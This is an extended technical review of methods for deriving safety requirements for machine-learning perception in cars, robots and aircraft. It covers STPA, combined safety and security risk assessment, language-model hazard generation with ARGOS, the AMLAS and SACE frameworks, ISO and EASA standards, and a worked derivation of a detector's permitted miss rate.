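STPA prompts engineers to ask how late is too late to brake, but they have to work out the answer from the physics. A car that slows by 8 m/s² on a dry road needs 25 m to stop from 72 km/h. If SMIRK brakes fully as soon as it recognises someone 80 m ahead, the car stops 55 m short, possibly for a person who would have waited at the kerb, and the driver behind has to react. To stop before reaching the person, the software can wait at most 2.75 seconds before braking, or 27 images at ten per second. On a wet road with half the grip, the car needs 50 m to stop, which leaves 1.5 seconds, or 15 images.

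The last step asks why a controller might do any of these things. The answers are causal scenarios, and each one suggests a requirement.

| Causal scenario | Requirement | Who or what it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| The training images contain nobody pushing a bicycle, and the network does not recognise such a person | The training and test data shall include people pushing bicycles | Data |
| Low sun makes the image unlike the training data, and the safety cage rejects it | The cage shall accept images of pedestrians in low sun | Safety cage |
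| The network places the pedestrian a metre too far to the side | The position error shall stay within 50 cm | Network |
| Very close to the car, only part of the body is in view, and the network loses the pedestrian | The software shall continue braking until the car stops or the driver overrides it | Braking software |
| The driver assumes that SMIRK sees everyone and looks away | The car shall tell the driver when SMIRK is not working, and the manual shall state its limits | Driver and display |

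Only one of the five requirements applies directly to the network. The fourth uses a few lines of ordinary code to hold the brakes, which removes a danger that would take a lot of work to remove by training. A guide-word analysis of the detector would have found the same loss of detection at close range, but it would probably have led analysts to demand a better detector.

Two controllers can also depend on each other. Uber's one-second delay before braking meant the braking command came too late whenever the operator was not looking. Anyone filling in the third row for that system would have had to consider such a case, though this is easy to say after the accident.

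### Does STPA find more?

Acar Celik and colleagues applied STPA to a learned perception component in 2022. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) cites applications of STPA including emergency braking for a highly automated car, a crane trolley and a collaborative robot. Such case studies show that people can carry out the analysis, but seldom whether another method would have found the same requirements.

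*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. At the University of Stuttgart, 21 bachelor's and master's students applied them to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students found more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but people with little or no experience took longer to apply it. The experiment found no significant difference in how easy the techniques were to understand or use, although 21 participants are too few to rule out a modest difference.

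The result favours STPA for finding system-level requirements. It is weaker evidence for learned components, because all three systems are conventional and engineers can write down their correct behaviour. A longer list of requirements also does not necessarily make a system safer, since ten extra requirements about minor warnings may improve safety less than one about the brakes.

STPA also leaves a gap between the requirements it produces and requirements that can be tested on the model. A developer cannot test "The network shall recognise people pushing bicycles", because it does not specify at what distance, in how many images or with how many failures. *The Missing Link* (2022) finds the same gap in safety cases for automated driving, which state safety requirements for the whole system but lack the argument connecting them to performance requirements for the perception component.

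### Accidents and attacks in one workflow

Attackers can also cause a detector's errors deliberately. Carmakers usually examine accidents and attacks separately. They use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from the functional safety standard ISO 26262, for accidents, and threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, for attacks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines HARA and TARA for camera perception in cars that drive themselves at least part of the time.

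Their workflow has six steps. Analysts define the perception system once for both the safety and security analyses, then list its functions and the assets an attacker might target, such as sensor data. They identify hazards and threats, assess the risks and classify them. Finally, they set safety goals and decide how to treat each threat. They rate a hazard by how severe the injury would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it, and a threat by its impact and how feasible the attack is.

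Pavlitska and colleagues apply the workflow to five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation to new situations, heavy demand for computing power, opaque decisions, physically implausible outputs and sensitivity to small changes in the input. For the last of these, the HARA describes a crash after a misclassification, and the TARA adds detail about who might cause it. For example, an attacker could put a sticker on a vehicle to make the network classify the road as empty, which could lead to a crash. They rate the feasibility of this attack as medium because the attacker has to get close, and rate uploading manipulated images to a training dataset as easier.

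The second threat leads to a requirement to monitor the dataset's integrity. A team thinking only about accidents would be unlikely to write this requirement, because nobody deliberately hides random labelling mistakes.

The safety and security analyses can also differ. The HARA table lists delayed perception as a hazard that leaves the driver no time to intervene, while the TARA table rates delayed outputs as a low risk that the company can accept and monitor. Both may be right, since an overloaded processor can slow the network down without any attacker. But an engineer who used only the TARA table might drop a time limit needed to protect pedestrians.

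Pavlitska and colleagues say that their ratings rest on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider group of experts. Their ratings of how controllable a hazard is depend on what they assume about the driver. For implausible outputs, they assume that the driver may be able to regain control. For deliberate attacks, they give the worst rating because a car at automation level 4 has no driver to fall back on. If they also assumed no driver for implausible outputs in the same car, those would be uncontrollable too. Under ISO 26262, changing one rating by one step usually moves the hazard by one class on a scale from A, the least demanding, to D.

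The rating below class A, QM (quality management), calls for no special safety measures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* argues that an AI component with this rating still needs an analysis of the hazards that arise without a malfunction. This precaution is reasonable because HARA in its original form covers malfunctions, and a network that misses an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian has not malfunctioned in the usual sense.

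The workflow ends with broad safety goals. One is to deliver perception information "within safety-critical deadlines", with no deadline given. SMIRK's limit of ten images per second is far more useful to a developer, although the workflow better explains why such a limit matters.

### Language models as analysts

All these methods take expert time, and engineers have to repeat much of the work when the design changes. *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (2024) presents a prototype that uses language models for part of this work. It uses a chain of prompts to generate safety requirements from a description of the vehicle function, then check them for redundancies and contradictions.

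Household robots pose a harder problem, because their owners can ask for almost anything and nobody can list the functions in advance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, propose a system that begins with the instruction itself. For "deliver hot soup while a child is playing", it works as follows:

1. A parser picks out the risk factors, here the child and the delivery.
2. The system looks up each factor in a rule base that experts have written. A child has the attributes "unpredictable" and "high lateral acceleration", and a delivery needs stability and a compliant grip.
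3. A language model combines the attributes of one, two or three factors into a hazard. Here, the child runs in front of the robot, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup spills over the child.
4. The system adds passages from safety standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots, and the robot's technical specification. The language model then writes a requirement. For the soup, it limits how sharply the robot may brake when it is carrying something hot and a collision threatens.

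The third step makes the process hard to do by hand. Ten risk factors give 10 single cases, 45 pairs and 120 triples, or 175 combinations for one instruction. Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios, an average of 7.6 per starting scenario.

The evaluation compared ARGOS with two simpler ways of using the same language model: a plain prompt and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning about the physics. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the scenarios out of 10. Three people with technical backgrounds in safety-critical systems then scored a random sample of 108 without knowing which method had produced them. The table lists the people's average score first, then Gemini's.

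| Method | Physically realistic | Finds rare hazards | Useful for writing requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6.97 / 8.88 | 6.43 / 6.24 | 6.49 / 7.21 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 7.34 / 8.84 | 5.29 / 6.66 | 5.46 / 7.45 |
| ARGOS | 7.94 / 9.46 | 7.26 / 8.56 | 7.34 / 8.91 |

People and the judge model both ranked ARGOS first on every criterion. People scored it 0.6 to 0.85 points higher than the better of the other two methods, which is encouraging but not a large lead, since scores for the same method typically vary by about two points. The reviewers disliked the step-by-step scenarios and called some of them "correct nonsense". For a task about delivering hot water, these scenarios described variations of the same slipping risk six times.

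Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge model's scores are about 1.5 points too high but that it ranks the methods correctly, although its ranking matched people's only for first place. On all three criteria, it put the two simpler methods in the opposite order. This matters because only the judge model assessed the finished requirements, where the differences are smaller. ARGOS scored 7.97 overall, compared with 7.85 without the safety standards, 7.28 without the attributes and 7.38 for a plain prompt. The attributes seem to account for most of the benefit. The 0.12-point gap for the standards is too small to rely on, because the judge model's ranking differed from people's where the scores were closer than they were for first place.

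When a robot carrying a bowl of soup brakes, the surface of the soup tilts, with a slope equal to the deceleration divided by gravity. In a bowl 16 cm wide, filled to 1 cm below the rim, steady braking at about 1.2 m/s² brings the soup to the edge. If the soup is 2 cm below the rim, the robot can brake twice as hard. ARGOS takes the limit in its soup requirement from the robot's technical specification, which cannot include how full the bowl is.

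Gentler braking also lengthens the stopping distance. From 1 m/s, the robot stops in 17 cm at 3 m/s² but needs 42 cm at 1.2 m/s². Unless the robot drives more slowly near children or detects them sooner, the requirement may cause a collision, and possibly the scald it was meant to prevent. Detecting them sooner is a requirement on the learned detector, but the soup requirement is written as if the robot can detect an imminent collision.

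In another example, a robot handles a rose near a balloon. The plain prompt produced a speed limit, which would not keep the thorns from bursting the balloon. ARGOS retrieved the attribute "thorn" and limited the force of the robot's hand. The force limit is closer to the real danger, but a thorn can burst a balloon with little force, and keeping the rose away from the balloon would be a simpler requirement. Such cases support Chen and colleagues' description of ARGOS as an assistant to experts, not a replacement for them.

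Nobody asked experts to write their own hazards for the same 48 scenarios, though that comparison would matter most to a safety engineer. The marks therefore show that ARGOS's scenarios are good, but not how many important hazards it missed.

### How often, and what else?

A requirement from any of these analyses usually names an error without setting an acceptable rate for it. "The car shall not fail to brake for a pedestrian" allows no failures, and no detector can achieve that. ISO 26262's classes do not set a rate either. Class D requires more rigorous development than class A, but it does not specify whether a network may miss 7% of pedestrians or 0.7%.

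Some hazard analyses yield numbers. In Khlaaf's example, an automated car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². This sets a limit for each manoeuvre but doesn't specify what fraction of manoeuvres may exceed it. Fault trees can include probabilities, as they do in aviation, but someone has to set a tolerable accident rate for the top event and justify the assumption that the branches are independent.

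Completeness is harder still, because an STPA table covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. With one command, four ways of being unsafe and four yes-or-no conditions (a pedestrian in the path, a driver already braking, a wet road, a car behind), there are 4 × 16 = 64 cases. A team can check all 64, and so complete the table in a formal sense, without considering fog if nobody listed it. ARGOS has the same limit in its rule base. If no expert has entered the thorns, the system has no thorn attribute to retrieve.

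Two teams that look for hazards separately can estimate how many they have both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found about half of all hazards, the total is about 30 / 0.5 = 60. Together the teams found 50, so about 10 remain undiscovered.

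The estimate assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find and that the teams think independently. If there are another 20 hazards that neither team could have imagined, the lists are the same and the estimate is still 60. A small overlap therefore shows that the search is far from finished, but a large one may only mean that the teams missed the same hazards. Two runs of one language model are likely to miss many of the same hazards.

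## What do assurance frameworks and standards ask engineers to specify?

A hazard analysis gives engineers a list of errors to prevent. Assurance frameworks and standards set out what engineers must specify next and what evidence the safety case needs. Companies can choose whether to adopt a framework, but regulators and customers often require them to follow a standard. The University of York has two complementary frameworks, SACE for a whole autonomous system and AMLAS for its ML component.

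### From the vehicle to the component

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) has eight stages, and engineers write safety requirements in the third and fourth. They should begin with a "safe operating concept" for the vehicle, which contains a definition of "sufficiently safe", system-level requirements and, where necessary, restrictions that apply after a failure. For instance, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may continue at low speed until it reaches somewhere safe.

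System-level requirements describe only behaviour that an observer outside the vehicle could see. For example, a car shall keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle brakes suddenly. Once the engineers have a design, they divide each requirement among the design's parts, then among the parts of those parts. SACE calls each level a "tier".

For example, a car may be required to stop at stop signs. At the top tier, the requirement concerns only the car and the sign. One tier down, the control software has to recognise the sign in time and the brakes have to provide a certain deceleration. Further down, the perception software needs its own requirement, and then so does the sign detector inside it. Limits found at a lower tier can also force changes higher up. If a bought-in sensor cannot meet its requirement, the designers may add a second sensor and divide the requirement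 differently. At every tier, they have to explain why the lower requirements preserve the intent of the higher one, not just link them to it.

SACE refers engineers to AMLAS when a requirement reaches a component that uses machine learning. The boundary between the two is slightly unclear, because SACE's introduction excludes requirements for individual components but its example architecture extends down to the detector. AMLAS starts from the requirements that the system safety process has allocated to the component. Its safety argument template includes the assumption that the process identified those requirements correctly, which the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify. A team using both frameworks therefore needs to extend SACE's justification one tier further than its introduction suggests.

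### Stage 1: what the component must do

The first two of AMLAS's six stages deal with requirements. They contain five activities.

| Activity | What engineers start with | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the scope | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Argue the scope | The material from activity 1 and a template | The top of the component's safety case |
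| 3. Develop ML requirements | The allocated requirements and the descriptions of system and environment | ML safety requirements |
| 4. Validate them | The ML safety requirements and the intent of the allocated ones | Validation results |
| 5. Argue that they are right | The results of activities 3 and 4 and a template | The part of the safety case about requirements |

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the activities with a detector that draws a box around each road sign in video frames and names the sign's type. The example concentrates on stop signs.

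For activity 1, the engineers first ask how many missed signs are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They might express this as misses per 1,000 miles, then divide by the number of stop signs a car passes in that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing any given sign. The camera records each sign in many frames, so they also consider how later software combines the detector's outputs. They then work out how far away the car must recognise the sign, given its speed and its braking on a bad road surface.

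These steps lead to three requirements on the component:

- SR1: The detector shall correctly detect any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 m.
- SR2: The probability of reporting a stop sign on the planned route where there is none shall be below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: The detector shall place stop signs within 1.2 m of their true position.

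Paterson and colleagues describe the steps but give no figures for them, so readers cannot recalculate the 95%. The 80 m is easier to check. A car travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h) that reacts for one second and then brakes at a gentle 2 m/s² covers 16 m before braking and 64 m while braking, a total of 80 m. From 60 mph, the limit on many British country roads, the same car would need more than 200 m. A distance of 80 m is adequate in a town but would mean hard braking on a fast road, so the ODD has to include a matching speed limit.

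SR1 can also be read in two ways. A car 80 m from the sign and travelling at 16 m/s reaches it in five seconds, or 150 frames at an assumed 30 frames a second. If the 95% applies to each sign separately, the detector may miss a given sign in at most seven of those frames, about a quarter of a second in total. If it applies to all frames together, the detector could meet the requirement by recognising 19 signs in every frame and never recognising the twentieth, in which case the car would drive through that junction.

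At 30 frames a second, SR2's 1% limit on false detections allows a false stop sign about every 3.3 seconds, or more than 1,000 an hour. No car could brake for all of them, so SR2 makes sense only if later software filters the reports. Suppose the software waits until the detector has reported a sign in three consecutive frames. If false reports occurred independently, three in a row would begin about once in nine hours of driving. But Paterson and colleagues mention that a detector might mistake trees and advertising boards for stop signs, and a board stays in view for several seconds. A filter that removes isolated errors would let the board through. SR2 therefore needs another requirement alongside it, either on the filter or on false signs that persist.

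In the second activity, engineers record all this in a safety case. Its top claim is that the component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment, and it includes descriptions of the system, the environment and the component as context. If any of these changes, the argument must be reviewed again. For example, if the manufacturer replaced the camera with one that takes ten frames a second, the wording of SR1 would stay the same, but the software would have 50 chances to recognise the sign instead of 150.

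### Stage 2: what the model must achieve

Activity 3 turns the component's requirements into numbers a developer can measure on the model. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend the component to do and the explicit requirements developers work from. In their example of a pedestrian detector, "in their correct position" becomes a rule that the box drawn round a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

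AMLAS requires engineers to specify at least one performance requirement and one robustness requirement. They must also record their assumptions about the rest of the system, such as how reliable the sensor is, and analyse the model's outputs for new failure modes. If they find one, they report it to the people responsible for the vehicle's hazard analysis, who may have to reassess a risk.

For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues replace all three component requirements with one measure, mean average precision (mAP). Their performance requirement, MLR1, requires an mAP of at least 0.90 for detecting a stop sign. A second requirement, MLR2, extends this to stated ranges of weather and lighting.

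A detector attaches a confidence score to each sign it reports, and developers choose a threshold below which the car ignores the report. A low threshold finds more signs but usually lets through more false reports, so recall rises and precision falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall for every threshold, and a perfect detector scores 1. Mean average precision is the average of these scores over all types of sign, so it equals average precision when there is only one type.

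Developers also need a rule for when a box counts as correct. They usually use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area that the two cover. Many tests accept a box if its IoU is at least 0.5.

mAP is attractive because it reflects missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes in a single figure. But fewer errors of one kind can then offset more errors of another.

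### Does a score of 0.90 guarantee the three requirements?

A detector could find 90% of stop signs with no false reports and miss the other 10% at every threshold. Its precision would be 1 up to a recall of 0.90, where the precision-recall curve ends, so its average precision would be 1 × 0.90 = 0.90. It would meet MLR1 while missing twice as many signs as SR1 allows.

Raising the limit to 0.95 would solve only part of the problem. Since precision can never exceed 1, a score of 0.95 requires the detector to find at least 95% of signs at some threshold, but at that threshold it may report far more false signs than SR2 permits. The score covers all thresholds and the car uses only one, so even a model with a perfect score will miss a fifth of all signs if the developers set the threshold above the scores it gives to that fifth.

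Conversely, a detector can meet SR1 and SR2 but fail MLR1. Suppose it finds 95% of signs and makes 95 false reports in 9,900 frames without a sign, a rate of 0.96%. Suppose also that its false and correct reports have the same distribution of confidence scores, so that precision is the same at every threshold. If the test set contains another 9,900 frames with a sign, the detector finds 9,405 of them, so its precision is 9,405 / 9,500 = 99% and its average precision is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94. If the test set contains only 100 frames with a sign, the detector finds 95, so its precision falls to 95 / 190 = 50% and its average precision to 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475.

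| Invented detector and test set | Average precision | MLR1 (at least 0.90) | SR1 (95% found) | SR2 (under 1% false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90%, no false reports | 0.90 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Finds 95%, 0.96% false; half the frames contain a sign | 0.94 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same detector; 1 frame in 100 contains a sign | 0.48 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The last two rows use the same detector and change only the share of frames that contain a sign, which is low on most roads. MLR1 does not specify this share, so whoever assembles the test set can decide whether the model passes.

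Position causes a different problem, because IoU compares boxes in the image and SR3 specifies a distance on the road. If a sign is 75 cm wide, a box that is 30 cm too far to one side has an IoU of 0.43 and fails the test, although 30 cm is well within the 1.2 m limit. A box centred on the sign but a quarter too small in both width and height has an IoU of 0.56 and passes. If the car judges distance from the size of that box, it will place a sign that is 80 m away at 107 m. At 80 m, the sign is about 16 pixels across in a camera image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, so an error of four pixels is enough to cause this.

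Paterson and colleagues recognise that the translation needs justifying. They say engineers have to show that the three component requirements are satisfied, which involves calculating distances from the video and showing that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates SR3. As worded, this check would show only that the model requirement rejects nothing that SR3 allows, but safety requires the converse, that every box that violates SR3 also violates the model requirement. With an IoU limit of 0.5, neither condition holds, as the two boxes show.

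The same article warns that a single threshold on one metric is rarely enough for safety and recommends several. When Paterson and colleagues later choose among candidate models, they suggest comparing missed and false signs directly, which avoids the difficulty. A better MLR1 would do this from the start, setting the 95% and 1% limits at the confidence threshold the car uses and adding a limit on position error in metres. Developers could still use mAP to compare models during training.

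### Review and simulation

Activity 4, validation by expert review or simulation, is meant to catch faults like these before anyone trains a model. In a review, domain experts read all the documents and judge whether a component that meets the ML requirements would make the system safe. An expert who knows how average precision works could find the 90% detector with pencil and paper. A vehicle engineer without that knowledge might accept 0.90 as a high score but would know what 1.2 m means at a junction, so the review needs both people.

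Engineers can run a simulation without a trained network, using a few lines of code that take the true position of each sign and add errors at the permitted rate.

The result depends on how those engineers distribute the errors, even if the detector misses 5% of frames in each case. If they drop frames at random, the simulated car will stop at practically every sign, because it has 150 chances to recognise each one. If they let the detector miss every twentieth sign completely, which the looser reading of SR1 allows, the car will fail to stop at 5% of junctions. A simulation can therefore validate a requirement only if it includes the most dangerous pattern of errors the requirement permits, and AMLAS gives no instructions for finding that pattern.

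In activity 5, the engineers argue that the ML requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones, using the validation results as evidence. They also have to explain which requirements they could not fully translate. Processing time is a typical example because a network's speed depends on the computer that runs it. SMIRK's limit of ten images a second is meaningful only for the network and its hardware together, so the team can test it only after integrating them.

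### What the standards for cars and aircraft add

Manufacturers also have to consider standards with a wider scope. Of the five most important documents at this step, four cover cars or other autonomous products and one covers aviation.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers break down the safety goal for each hazard into hardware and software requirements. The standard's numerical limits, such as one dangerous failure in 100 million hours for class D, apply only to random hardware failures.

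ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system is working as designed, such as when the network misses a sign in low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such errors and choose an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. They then set a validation target, such as a number of test hours without a dangerous error.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts both approaches to AI in road vehicles. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less formal agreement than a full standard. The main subjects of ISO/PAS 8800 include deriving the AI system's requirements from the vehicle's and specifying requirements on data.

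UL 4600, an American standard, is built around the safety case. It lists many topics the case must address and requires indicators that show whether the safety claims still hold once the product is in use.

In its concept paper on AI guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks companies that want approval for an AI system to record requirements for the learned part separately from those for the surrounding system, and to define the learned part's operating conditions. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that a new version, from June, had extended the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation.

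The examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the documents. The last one concerns an aircraft on the ground.

| Document | What engineers might write for a sign detector | What they still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No malfunction shall make the car drive past a stop sign; class C | How often a network without a fault may miss a sign |
| ISO 21448 | Signs missed in low sun shall cause fewer than a stated number of collisions per million miles | The number |
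| ISO/PAS 8800 | The detector shall find the sign in 95% of frames, and the training images shall include low sun | The metric and the percentage |
| UL 4600 | A claim, with evidence, that 95% is enough, and a count of missed signs on the road | The evidence, and the count that triggers action |
| EASA's guidance | The detector shall find signs at runway entrances in a stated range of visibility and taxiing speeds | The detection rate |

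The five documents overlap less than one might expect. For example, ISO 26262 applies if a faulty memory chip corrupts the network's weights and the car misses a sign. ISO 21448 applies if an undamaged network misses the same sign because a branch covers half of it, and a team that had applied only ISO 26262 might have no requirement for this case. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to covering the step from SR1 to MLR1, but none of the five sets an acceptable error rate for a learned detector.

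### The aviation standard is still a draft

Aviation does not yet have a published counterpart to ISO/PAS 8800. SAE International, a US engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write one (SAE ARP6983, EUROCAE ED-324). The committee wants regulators to recognise the document as a means of compliance, an accepted way for a company to show that its product meets the rules.

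In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the response as extensive and notes that EASA later referred to the draft in its first proposal for AI rules.

The publication date has slipped at least twice. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the joint committee, gave a target of June 2026, and the annual report gave the third quarter of 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the working group responsible, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

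EASA's rules are unfinished as well. The comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not published its responses, according to AVweb. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. A company that wants to certify a learned component in late 2026 can therefore read the draft of ED-324 and EASA's guidance, but neither the standard nor the rules that refer to it are final.

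Three companion reports, including one on use cases, are due in June 2027. A standard can require engineers to derive a component's error rate without showing them how, so they may learn more from a worked example than from the standard. If the dates hold, they will have to wait six months for the use-case report.

### Who should supply the derivation?

Shahbeigi and Hawkins's criticism of AMLAS and SACE also applies to the standards, which set out what engineers must show but give little help with deriving the figure they must justify.

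The frameworks leave acceptable risk targets to be set within each application domain. AMLAS treats these targets as an input, which Hawkins and colleagues expect to come from domain experts or regulations. The engineers may also compare the new system with an existing one or consult the people it affects. For a system that screens X-rays for cancer, the acceptable error rates depend on how well radiologists perform the same task and on whether a doctor checks the result, neither of which is relevant to a system that recognises stop signs.

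Even within aviation, EUROCAE says, software whose failure would be catastrophic needs the highest assurance level in a large passenger aircraft but may need only the third highest in many small ones. A general framework that set one error rate for all of these systems would be wrong for most of them.

SACE assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" exists, so it gives engineers less guidance in domains that have not agreed on one. Hawkins and colleagues describe a British consultation on self-driving cars that offered the public three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, and something safer than the average driver. None won a majority. Parliament later chose careful and competent drivers as the benchmark in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but the Act does not quantify that benchmark, for example as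 a rate of missed stop signs.

That answer addresses only part of the criticism. The number of missed signs society should accept depends on the domain, but arithmetic can show whether a mAP of 0.90 guarantees a 95% detection rate, for tumours as well as for signs. Under a general framework, engineers could therefore search for a counterexample, a model that meets every ML requirement but breaks one of the component's requirements, before they accept the translation. Engineers using AMLAS are already asked to justify the translation, so the search would be a small addition.

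## How is a system-level failure target turned into a model error rate?

Converting a limit on accidents into a limit on a network's errors takes a chain of calculations, and published examples of the whole chain are rare. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through one for a system that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew when they approach one. The system can also brake by itself, but the calculation covers only the warning. Pai keeps most of the figures from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), which analysed an earlier version of the system.

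### A budget for missed signs

Aviation regulators set quantitative safety objectives, which limit the average probability of a harmful event, usually per flight hour. The limit is lower for events that can do more harm. For "minor" effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, it is one in 1,000 flight hours. Dmitriev and colleagues rated a failure of the warning as minor because pilots look for the signs themselves and the system only backs them up.

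Engineers have so far divided these objectives among hardware parts only. Software gets a development assurance level from A (the strictest) to E, which determines how rigorously developers must work but sets no failure rate. The level depends on what the system does. In slides by the Technical University of Munich (TUM), a related sign classifier gets level D if it assists the pilot, C if it can also stop the aircraft, and A or B if the aircraft taxis autonomously, although all three versions use the same kind of network. Pai expects regulators to require both a level and a failure rate for learned components. *AI Safety*, a paper on two-class detectors, points out that EASA, in its guidance, already asks for a link between performance metrics and the safety assessment.

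The fault tree allows the detector to miss signs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, so the limit per sign is half that, 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000. Pai keeps the 2 × 10⁻⁴ figure, as a limit per taxi operation, but corrects the tree. The earlier version treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function, but a detector can miss a sign while everything is switched on and working.

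Pai also enters the network's errors in the tree as an event with a probability, which engineers normally do only for random hardware failures. Khlaaf's objection that software fails systematically applies here. Pai answers that the randomness comes from the images the network receives, not from the network itself, so its failure probability is the total frequency of the images it gets wrong. Suppose a network misses every frosted sign and no others. If one image in 20 shows frost, its miss probability is 5%. At an airport where frost is twice as common in the images, the same network's miss probability is 10%.

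### Six detections out of twelve

Ordinary code collects twelve of the network's outputs and confirms a sign if at least six of them are detections, in any order. The network therefore does not have to find the sign in every image.

The figure of twelve images comes from the aircraft's speed and stopping distance. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s (30 knots), an aircraft covers 46 m during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². The system has to detect signs from 85 m away, which leaves 19 m for taking images. The aircraft covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, enough time for twelve images at about ten a second.

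The component fails to confirm a sign if the network misses it in at least seven images. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent of each other, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = sum of C(12, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ for m = 7 to 12

C(12, *m*) is the number of ways to choose which *m* of the twelve images are misses. (Pai prints the last exponent as n − 1 in two places, but the results require n − *m*.) For a miss rate of 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight misses add 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ and more than eight add almost nothing, so the total is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. The total would reach the target at a miss rate of about 0.124, so Pai's requirement of 0.1 leaves a margin.

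The permitted miss rate depends heavily on the voting rule. The same formula gives these limits for other rules:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image that meets the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 5 | 17.3% |
| 6 | 12.4% |
| 7 | 8.3% |
| 12 | 0.0017% |

Pai reads slightly higher limits off a graph, 17.7% for five detections and 8.7% for seven. If the component had to decide from a single image, the network could miss only 0.02% of signs, which would be extremely hard to achieve. With the vote, a target a hundred times stricter would only halve the permitted miss rate, to about 6%.

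Dmitriev and colleagues allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required five detections. According to Pai, they used the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur when there is no fixed number of chances, so it assigns some probability to 13 misses in 12 images. They acknowledged that the binomial is more precise, and Pai calls their justification for using the Poisson weak. Under the binomial formula, their two figures give a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is twice the target but equal to the budget before it was halved.

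### From the formula to a test set

Pai turns these results into ten requirements. Four pairs express the same limit in two ways, so there are really six.

| Applies to | Requirement | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Component, per taxi operation | Probability of not confirming a sign below 2 × 10⁻⁴; of confirming it, at least 0.9998 | 1, 2 |
| Voting code | Confirm at six or more detections; reject at seven or more misses | 3, 4 |
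| Network, per image | Miss probability at most 0.1; detection probability at least 0.9 | 5, 6 |
| Network, over twelve images | Share of misses at most 0.187 | 7 |
| Network, over all images it may meet | Error rate at most 0.124 | 8 |
| Network, on the test set | Miss rate at most 0.1; recall at least 0.9 | 9, 10 |

The limit of 0.187 makes sense only as a limit on an average. It is the average number of misses in twelve images (1.2) plus one standard deviation (1.04), divided by twelve. Applied to every group of twelve, it would allow two misses but not three, although the voting code tolerates six. A network that misses each image independently with a probability of 10% would exceed the limit in 11% of groups.

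Nobody can measure a network's error rate over all the images it may meet, so developers estimate it from a test set. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent samples needed to keep the estimate close to the true rate:

samples ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true rates, and δ is an upper limit on the probability of a larger gap. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. The required number of samples is then ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393. A network that misses 10% in such a test very probably misses less than 11.2% in use, provided the test images represent that use.

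The inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so it requires more samples than most cases need, as Pai notes. A normal approximation for miss rates near 10% would require only about 6,800 samples. Either way, the samples have to be independent.

### Do twelve images give twelve chances?

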